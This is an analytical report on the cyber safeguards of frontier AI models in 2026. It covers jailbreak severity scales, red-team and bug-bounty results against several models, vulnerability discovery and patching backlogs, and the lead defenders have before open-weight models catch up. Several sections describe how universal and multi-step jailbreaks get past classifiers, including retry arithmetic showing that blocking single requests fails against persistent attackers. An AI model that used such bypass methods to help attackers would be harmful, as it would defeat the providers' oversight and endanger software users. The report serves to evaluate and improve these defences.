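Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests in the safety margin, which they block on purpose even though the requests are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. In the invented picture library, a minor jailbreak might get the model to explain a memory error that any scanner would find. A narrow one might get it to turn that crash into control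 of the program, while a universal one would let the attacker do the same with other software.

Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. It thinks that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make serious ones difficult and to find them before attackers do.

OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks too. Its GPT-5.6 system card argues that a model gives attackers meaningful help only over dozens to hundreds of steps. If every step needs its own jailbreak, the attacker needs more resources and the model's work gets worse.

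This argument depends on how often an attacker can retry. Suppose an attack has 50 steps, and each prompt has an independent 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. With one try per step, the whole attack succeeds only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). With up to three tries per step, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole attack about 95% of the time. The attacker would typically be blocked five or six times. A provider that only blocks individual requests would usually fail to stop this attacker. If it also investigated accounts with repeated blocks, it would have a chance to intervene.

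Some misuse needs no jailbreak at all, because harmless-looking parts can add up to a harmful whole.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is meant to help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first and to give governments a common standard for deciding when to act. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it.

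Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
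| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak can therefore be very easy to use and still produce nothing that would interest an expert hacker. Its capability gain is lower if only an expert could separate its good results from its useless ones, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

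The assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced a critical new flaw in widely used software, the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, or it becomes much more dangerous when combined with another known jailbreak.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

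Under this rule, the rating in Anthropic's Log4Shell example changes over time. In December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have had a positive capability gain, so the other three axes would have counted. Today the gain is zero, so the same behavior is rated CJS-0.

The Amazon bypass, a jailbreak that took two models offline, would probably also be rated "Informational" unless the assessors used their discretion to raise the rating. According to Anthropic, weaker models could match everything Fable 5 had produced, which implies a capability gain of zero.

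### Should severity depend on rival models?

There is a good case for comparing a jailbreak with what attackers already have, because a response team has limited time and should spend it on jailbreaks that give attackers something new. Anthropic plans to start deploying fixes for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, which would be impractical if every trivial bypass qualified. An agreed scale might also have given officials in June a reason to wait for a technical assessment before acting.

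But the results a tester shows may understate what the jailbreak can do. A responsible tester might demonstrate it on an old flaw because the result is safe to share. That result would show no capability gain, but the same jailbreak might also reveal an unknown flaw. Before scoring the gain as zero, assessors should try the jailbreak on problems that only the strongest model can solve.

GPT-5.5 may be able to find a flaw, but that helps an attacker only if its safeguards let the request through. If an attacker would have to jailbreak both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 to find the flaw, neither company can fairly excuse its failure by pointing to the other's model. A fairer comparison is with what an attacker can get without a jailbreak, for instance from a scanner or an open-weight model.

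OpenAI rates jailbreaks without reference to rivals. For GPT-6 Astra, it first measures how much forbidden work a jailbreak unlocks, and then how much of the model's skill remains, since some jailbreaks make a model less competent. Under this method, a jailbreak that let the model search for flaws such as Log4Shell would be rated as severe today as in 2021.

OpenAI's method measures how badly the safeguards have failed, which its engineers need to know even when the output is harmless. A government deciding whether to suspend a model has more use for Anthropic's method, which measures how much danger the failure adds. A common standard should report both, so that a low danger rating does not hide a serious weakness in the classifiers. It may be possible to combine the methods, because OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system.

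### Tests of Fable 5

Anthropic and several outside groups tried to break Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the launch. SC Media summarises the results.

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated attacks lasting 400 turns, with the ability to go back after a block | 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8 |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for specific, simpler tasks, and no universal ones |
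| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Unnamed partner | Single requests using 30 publicly known techniques | None worked |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours of trying to create ransomware | Failed |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days of trying to exploit a Firefox flaw | Succeeded |
| AISI | About two days of testing | Jailbreaks for single requests and some multi-step actions, but no complete long attack |

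Fable 5 did about ten times better than Opus 4.8 against the automated attacks. Anthropic notes that most of the tasks were simple, that some only required encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks. Simple tasks can still matter, since encrypting a victim's files is the central step in a ransomware attack.

10a Labs and Trajectory Labs tested the safeguards on Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, and Trajectory Labs tested an earlier version of the safeguards. Trajectory Labs' success shows that patient specialists could get a real exploit past the earlier version, but the launch version might have stopped them.

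AISI tested the final version and developed a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a few hours. About 100,000 attempts in the public bounty had produced nothing comparable, which suggests that the testers' skill matters far more than the number of attempts. AISI warns that these are interim results from a compressed schedule, and that the time it took does not measure Fable 5's relative robustness and should not be compared with its tests of other models.

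Anthropic concluded in the system card that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The evidence supports this for complete attacks, which AISI did not achieve, but not for single requests. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections usefully slow attackers but are unlikely to stop those with enough time, resources and motivation to keep trying.

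### Tests of OpenAI's models

AISI had more success against GPT-5.6. It tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response to the findings. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without reducing its skill.

OpenAI gave AISI information that an attacker would not have, including the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the AI system that judges flagged content, and the classifiers' results in real time. An outsider would probably have needed much longer to find jailbreaks. OpenAI worked to fix the specific ones that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

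OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the success rate for this jailbreak fell to zero.

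A separate test suggests that cyber misuse is harder to recognise than biological misuse. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases and 94.8% of the biological ones.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI focused on improving the model's own refusals, and tested them with the classifiers off. One test uses a fixed set of hostile prompts written by other AI models. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it harder for Astra to score well simply by recognising familiar attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%. These results may overstate the improvement, because the attackers wrote the fixed set of prompts to defeat earlier models.

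In the other test, the attacker can read each answer and change its approach over several turns. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the defence as successful only if all n fail. This standard is demanding because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist all 100 out of 100 only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Astra did better than earlier models on this test, even though the attackers differed considerably from those used in its training.

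OpenAI then tested Astra together with its other safeguards. Known cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. Including the variations makes this result more convincing, because a safeguard can learn to recognise one prompt without recognising similar ones. However, a search for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

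Four private organisations also tested Astra and received feedback on which safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which is encouraging. However, the system card's account of jailbreak testing includes no rounds by AISI like those for GPT-5.6, so the evidence that Astra's cyber safeguards are stronger comes mostly from OpenAI and testers it chose.

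These results may not apply to the newest models. OpenAI has to train and tune some of its classifiers separately for each model, so GPT-6.2 Astra could be easier or harder to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested both models on simulated networks in December, but it had switched off the cyber safeguards, so those tests did not measure how easily they can be bypassed. Anthropic considers the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as robust as those on Fable 5.1, although they block far fewer requests. Outside testers would need to attack the new classifiers to confirm that they are as robust.

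### Why finding no bypass is weak evidence

A company's failure to find a jailbreak does not prove that none exists. Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and any competent team has a 5% chance of finding it. Four teams working independently would all miss it 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If 100 equally competent groups of attackers then looked for it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99%. Any group that found it could use it or sell it.

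Another weakness of bug bounties is that they reveal only what people choose to submit. Someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may earn more by not reporting it. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, but an attacker has no reason to use them. A provider can catch an unreported jailbreak only by noticing it in the activity of the accounts that use it.

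The effort a jailbreak takes is more informative than whether one exists. *State of Jailbreaks*, by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), reports that every frontier model remained vulnerable, but that the time needed to jailbreak them varied enormously. For some models, it rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. Progress was uneven across types of misuse, and Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

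Davies attributes the gains to investment in safeguards, because more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so a company cannot expect its next model to be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

Seven hours is a large improvement on 10 minutes, but it is still less than a day's work for an expert, which is little effort for a working browser exploit. The effort becomes a serious obstacle if the attacker has to repeat it often because the provider keeps detecting the jailbreak, blocking it and banning the account. A useful measure of safeguards would therefore include how long a jailbreak keeps working after its first use.

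Companies could also estimate how many jailbreaks their testers have missed by comparing what different teams find. If one team finds ten jailbreaks and another finds eight, and four are the same, a standard method for estimating animal populations gives an estimate of about 20 in total (10 × 8 / 4). The teams have found 14 of them, so about six remain. The method assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher, and the ones they missed are likely to be those that only the most skilled attackers would find.

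## What the split has changed for defenders and attackers

Since April, approved defenders have had access to AI models whose full cyber abilities are not available to the public. In those eight months, they have found a great many flaws, but software makers have fixed far fewer. Attackers have also used AI more since September, often through open models, where no provider can refuse their requests.

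### What approved users have found

The largest figures come from Anthropic. Project Glasswing's partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The blogger claudenews reports another 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (2026). Anthropic's June total of more than 10,000 counted only serious flaws, so comparing it with the October figure would exaggerate the growth.

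Outsiders can check the figure of 5,500 much better than the figure of 129,000. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws it finds in open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had confirmed 4,576 of these by 26 August and 6,009 by 2 November. The figure of 5,500 for early October is therefore about right. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly patch flaws in their own products without any of this appearing on the dashboard. The figure of 129,000 therefore depends on the partners' own judgement of what counts as a verified flaw, and it doesn't show how many they repaired.

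Anthropic also estimated that "the true impact is likely at least five times higher". claudenews is right to be wary of that estimate, since verifying a flaw does not fix it.

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses this complaint. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the finding. Changing any detail would change the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that outsiders can recalculate the hash once the details come out to confirm that nobody has altered them. But a matching hash does not show that the flaw is real or important, and the ledger does not cover what partners find in their own products.

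OpenAI has published smaller but more specific results. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla's rating makes the result more convincing, since Mozilla has no reason to exaggerate OpenAI's success. The model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than previously thought. In August, according to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws linked to privilege escalation in a well-known operating system kernel, three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five flaws in a mobile operating system. OpenAI was still working with maintainers to disclose and fix them.

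GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and produced exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. Maintainers could fix those 948 first, since the exploits show that an attacker can use them. The other 45% are not necessarily safe, because another model or a patient expert might still exploit them.

Public records also show a surge in disclosed flaws. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla, added to the public register. The June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Large companies usually register a flaw when they release the fix, so they were probably repairing more flaws as well as finding more. Epoch AI notes that part of the rise may come from more interest in finding bugs.

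The security company VulnCheck reaches a much less flattering conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts 442 registered flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published this year. The two results are compatible because VulnCheck counts only flaws whose public record names Anthropic, while Epoch AI counts serious flaws in major products no matter who found them or how. A company that uses Mythos on its own code doesn't have to credit the model, so VulnCheck's figure is a minimum for Anthropic's contribution. Epoch AI's figure includes a lot of work that didn't involve restricted models.

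### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

The best public data on repairs covers the open-source flaws that Anthropic itself finds. The table shows their progress from discovery to patch, using Anthropic's (2026) figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Findings that a person has tried to reproduce |
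| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Real flaws, including known ones and ones the maintainer may choose not to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review, and 3,225 sent directly, which may contain errors |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which the project has released a fix, whether or not users have installed it |

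Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them. Critics often divide the number of fixes by the number of candidate flaws, which gives less than 2%. That figure is a reasonable measure of how much of the whole job remains, but judging maintainers by it is unfair because they cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

The number of fixes is in dispute. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 in the ledger, while the dashboard lists 629. One possible reason is that the ledger withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, so a project may release a fix before the ledger shows it. In September, Garrity (2026), a VulnCheck researcher, found a similar mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, with 421 patches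 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Garrity also found that Anthropic's lists of registered flaws did not agree with one another. Until Anthropic reconciles its records, 629 is the better estimate of released patches.

The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled since spring. On 22 May, the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, or 6%, according to a message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), a software security project. But the number of unpatched reports has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, and the total of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports they already have. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some of those reports are mistaken and others arrived too recently for anyone to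 have written a patch.

Firefox's maintainers moved faster. Bot Mutiny reports that Mozilla began adding fixes soon after it received OpenAI's bug reports. Mozilla has a paid security team, its browser updates itself, and each bug report came with a test that reproduced the flaw. Most open-source projects have neither a paid security team nor automatic updates.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

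When Anthropic announced its programme for infrastructure and open-source software in October, it wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", although Glasswing partners had found many flaws. Security experts Todd interviewed for *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider repair the bottleneck. Models have made finding flaws much faster, but people still do most of the verifying, reporting and patching.

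Verification is the first point where findings pile up. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each finding, judge how serious it is and write a report. Between late August and early November, Claude models produced about 174 new candidate findings a day, while the firms reviewed about 20 a day. By November, more than 31,000 candidates had not been reviewed. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

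The reviewers' work is hard to automate because whether a flaw is dangerous depends on how people use the software. Garrity says a maintainer has to answer questions such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether the fault is a security problem or only a bug, and whether the project ever promised to protect users from it. A program that uses the invented picture library only to open its own icons might contain the memory error and still be safe, because no attacker can give it a picture.

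The number of real flaws among the waiting candidates is very uncertain. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, and at that rate nearly 30,000 of the rest would be real. But Anthropic prioritises serious findings for review, so the reviewed candidates may not be typical.

The curl project, which maintains a program that moves data between computers, had a much worse experience. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by 6 November. Poireault reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Even if the other nine are all real, only 44% of the analysed reports would be correct. At that rate, the waiting candidates would contain about 14,000 real flaws. Curl has had years of intensive testing, so it may have fewer easy-to-find flaws left than most projects.

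Anthropic's confirmation rate rose from 91.4% in late August to 94.2% in November, but better findings cannot explain the whole rise. Over that period, the number of confirmed findings grew by 1,433, while the number of reviewed findings grew by only 1,368. Anthropic must therefore have changed the verdict on some older findings or removed some from the count. These changes may have been justified, but they make the rate a poor guide to whether the model is improving.

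Duplicate reports also waste maintainers' time. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. By November it had cut that count by about a third, to 3,225, after finding that many of the reports were duplicates and withdrawing some others. Recognising that two differently worded reports describe the same bug can take a maintainer as long as checking a new one.

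Sending maintainers unverified reports removes the delay at the security firms by leaving the checking to maintainers. This can be sensible, since Stenberg knows curl far better than an outside reviewer does, and a project that wants every report early can fix the worst flaws sooner. But checking can also take a lot of time. If each of Stenberg's 34 reports took an hour, he spent 34 hours confirming six minor flaws. Anthropic's OSS Scanner lets maintainers decide whether to take on this work, since they request the scans and sort through the results themselves.

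A maintainer who cannot check every report has to rely on the severity ratings, and those have been too high. Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. When nearly every finding is rated urgent, the ratings don't help maintainers decide what to fix first. A working exploit is better evidence of urgency, so producing exploits is one way the restricted models could reduce the backlog instead of adding to it.

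Delay also makes some of the work pointless. Garrity counted 18 flaws that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. In those cases, somebody else had found the flaw while Anthropic's report was pending, and an attacker could do the same.

A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the ratings company Moody's, organisations typically take three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Because attackers also learn about vulnerabilities from patches, a surge in patches can temporarily put slow organisations at greater risk while protecting those that install them quickly.

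### Paying for the repairs

The companies have responded to the backlog with money and people. Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund will begin with a few large pilot grants. Anthropic describes three purposes for them:

- patching existing flaws in widely used projects
- automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy
- redesigning projects so that whole classes of attack no longer work.

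Rewriting code in a programming language that checks every memory access could do the most to reduce the imbalance between finding flaws and fixing them. If a project rewrites its image-reading code this way, maintainers no longer have to repair its memory errors one at a time. But a rewrite can take years and introduce new mistakes, so it does little about the flaws already waiting to be fixed.

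Suppose an engineer takes one day, at a cost of $1,000, to check a candidate and fix it if necessary. Clearing the 31,590 candidates that the security firms have not reviewed would then cost about $32 million, slightly less than the fund. However, the fund pays in credits, not salaries, and few people know a given project well enough to change it safely. For many projects, only one or two volunteers do.

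The expert review described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) addresses the shortage of people more directly. It should prevent experiences like Stenberg's, but it can grow only as fast as OpenAI and Trail of Bits can find engineers. Comparing it with Anthropic's bulk reports would require knowing how many hours maintainers spent per serious flaw fixed under each approach.

### Attacks since September

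On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

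Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total also includes breaches that did not. A break-in at one supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

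On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-6 Cyber over fears that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

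An earlier case shows how AI can speed up an attack without finding a new flaw. In late May, researchers at the security company Sysdig documented an attacker using an AI agent after a break-in. The attacker had got in through a flaw in Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code. HaystackID, a data services company, notes in its newsletter that the US cybersecurity agency had added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April. Anyone who had installed the patch by late May was protected against this flaw. The agent helped after the attacker got in, when an intruder normally has to explore an unfamiliar system by hand.

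If most AI-assisted attacks are like this, limits on finding zero-days and writing exploits address a danger that is not yet common. The limits may be part of the reason. Attackers who cannot get a strong model to write a new exploit have to use known flaws and stolen passwords, which would explain the unoriginal attacks that the British centre describes. But the attacks could also be unoriginal because attackers do not need new exploits when so many organisations leave old flaws unpatched.

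Attackers may use open models because Claude and ChatGPT refuse to help them. If so, the refusals at least make them work with weaker tools. But attackers may instead choose open models because these are cheap and leave no records with an American company, in which case they would use them even if the refusals stopped.

Resold access is a more direct problem for the providers. Buyers of ordinary accounts still face the public safeguards, but they can get help with permitted tasks and, if banned, buy another account and keep trying jailbreaks. If any of the accounts belong to vetted users, the buyers get much more access. Approved accounts have login rules, device limits and monitoring to prevent this, but most of these controls do not apply to public accounts.

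### How long the defenders' lead has lasted

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. In June 2026, it estimated that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

OpenAI needed only about three. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, though it may have remembered some answers. Mythos Preview had fully exploited about half of the benchmark's flaws. Anthropic's estimate was for "many" companies, so it could still prove right for the industry as a whole, but it was too long for OpenAI, its closest rival.

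Astra's arrival did not end the defenders' lead, because Astra refuses to write exploits for the public. The lead ends for most attackers when they can use an equally capable model without safeguards, and an open-weight model is the easiest way to get one. The dates so far are:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Glasswing partners Mythos Preview | – |
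| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class with cyber safeguards, to the public | 2 months |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra with cyber safeguards | 5 months |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 months |

It is unclear whether K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos Preview at hacking. K3.1 Pro scored 81% in Moonshot's own test, but Moonshot used different flaws from those in ExploitBench and gave the model hints. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same tasks with the same tools.

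Estimates of the general gap between open-weight and restricted models vary. If the gap is eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in about December 2026. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with proprietary models released at least three months earlier, which implies a gap of at least three months. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a broad index of abilities on 3 December. A broad index is an imperfect guide to cyber ability, because a model can be close to the leaders at writing or mathematics and further behind at exploiting software, especially if its maker has tried to limit that ability.

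Some defenders also had access for much less than the full eight-month gap. The first Glasswing partners had almost seven months with Mythos Preview and its successors before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and the organisations that joined in June had about five. A security team that first gained access when Anthropic opened its new tiers on 6 October had 29 days. That team started with Mythos 5.1, which is stronger than Mythos Preview, so it may still find flaws that K3.1 Pro's users cannot. But those users can already look for easier flaws in the team's products.

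HaystackID writes that those who are left out "inherit the threat model without the tool". This was truer in May, when the newsletter's example took place, than it is now. Both companies now let the public use strong models to look for flaws, but a maintainer without special access may still struggle to get a working exploit that proves a flaw is urgent.

The first partners' seven months would be plenty of time to repair a single flaw, but it was too short for tens of thousands of findings, because most of them spent that time waiting for someone to check them. An attacker whose model is as good as the defenders' will tend to find the same flaws, and maintainers had patched only 629 of those that Anthropic found in open-source software. In August OpenAI warned that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare". Judging by these numbers, adding reviewers and maintainers would protect more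 people than extending the window by a month or two.

### Separating the split from other causes

The figures for both defenders and attackers have risen since April, but neither increase measures the split's effect. Over the same months, models improved everywhere, more people began looking for flaws, and victims and journalists became more likely to notice when an attack involved AI. There are also no figures for what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, or to no one.

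The providers also choose which of their successes to count. AI companies and their partners benefit from reporting many verified flaws, while a security vendor like VulnCheck gets attention by arguing that the real number is lower. Independent evidence, such as Mozilla's severity ratings and Stenberg's verdicts, covers only a few projects.

Prevented attacks are harder still to count, because a flaw that is fixed in time usually leaves no victim. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 registered flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. It treats this as a sign that the findings were unimportant, and some probably were, but the number would be just as low if defenders had fixed dangerous flaws before attackers learned of them.

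Comparing organisations that gained access at different times would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploited ten new flaws a month in the products of the first Glasswing partners before April and 14 a month afterwards. On its own, this would suggest that access did nothing. If the figure for similar companies that had to wait until October rose from ten to 20 over the same period, access may have prevented six exploited flaws a month:

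(14 − 10) − (20 − 10) = −6.

The result would be misleading because the two groups differ in other ways. Anthropic chose its first partners because so many people depend on their software. Attackers might also have moved from the protected products to the unprotected ones, which would make access look more effective than it was. A provider with more qualified applicants than it can review, as Anthropic has for Red Team Access, could avoid the first problem by drawing lots to decide whose application to review first. The early and late groups would then be alike on average, and applicants would wait no longer overall than they do now.

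Investigators could collect better evidence about attackers by recording, after a break-in, which model the intruder used, whether it was an open model or one accessed through an ordinary account or a stolen vetted one, and whether the attack relied on a known flaw. Providers could add what happened after they refused someone or closed an account, at least when the same person reappeared elsewhere. If banned users often switched to open models, refusing them would have helped only if they did less damage with those models.

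The most informative test may use flaws that defenders have already fixed. Researchers would give each new open-weight model the unpatched software, without internet access or hints, and record which flaws it finds and exploits. The model's training data would have to end before the flaws became public. If K3.1 Pro could exploit a flaw that a Glasswing partner had patched in May, early access would have let the partner fix it about six months before this model could have helped an attacker exploit it. If no open model could exploit the flaw for years, the early repair would have mattered less. Researchers would also need to know how many machines were running the patched version when the open model came out, because the early repair would have protected only those machines.
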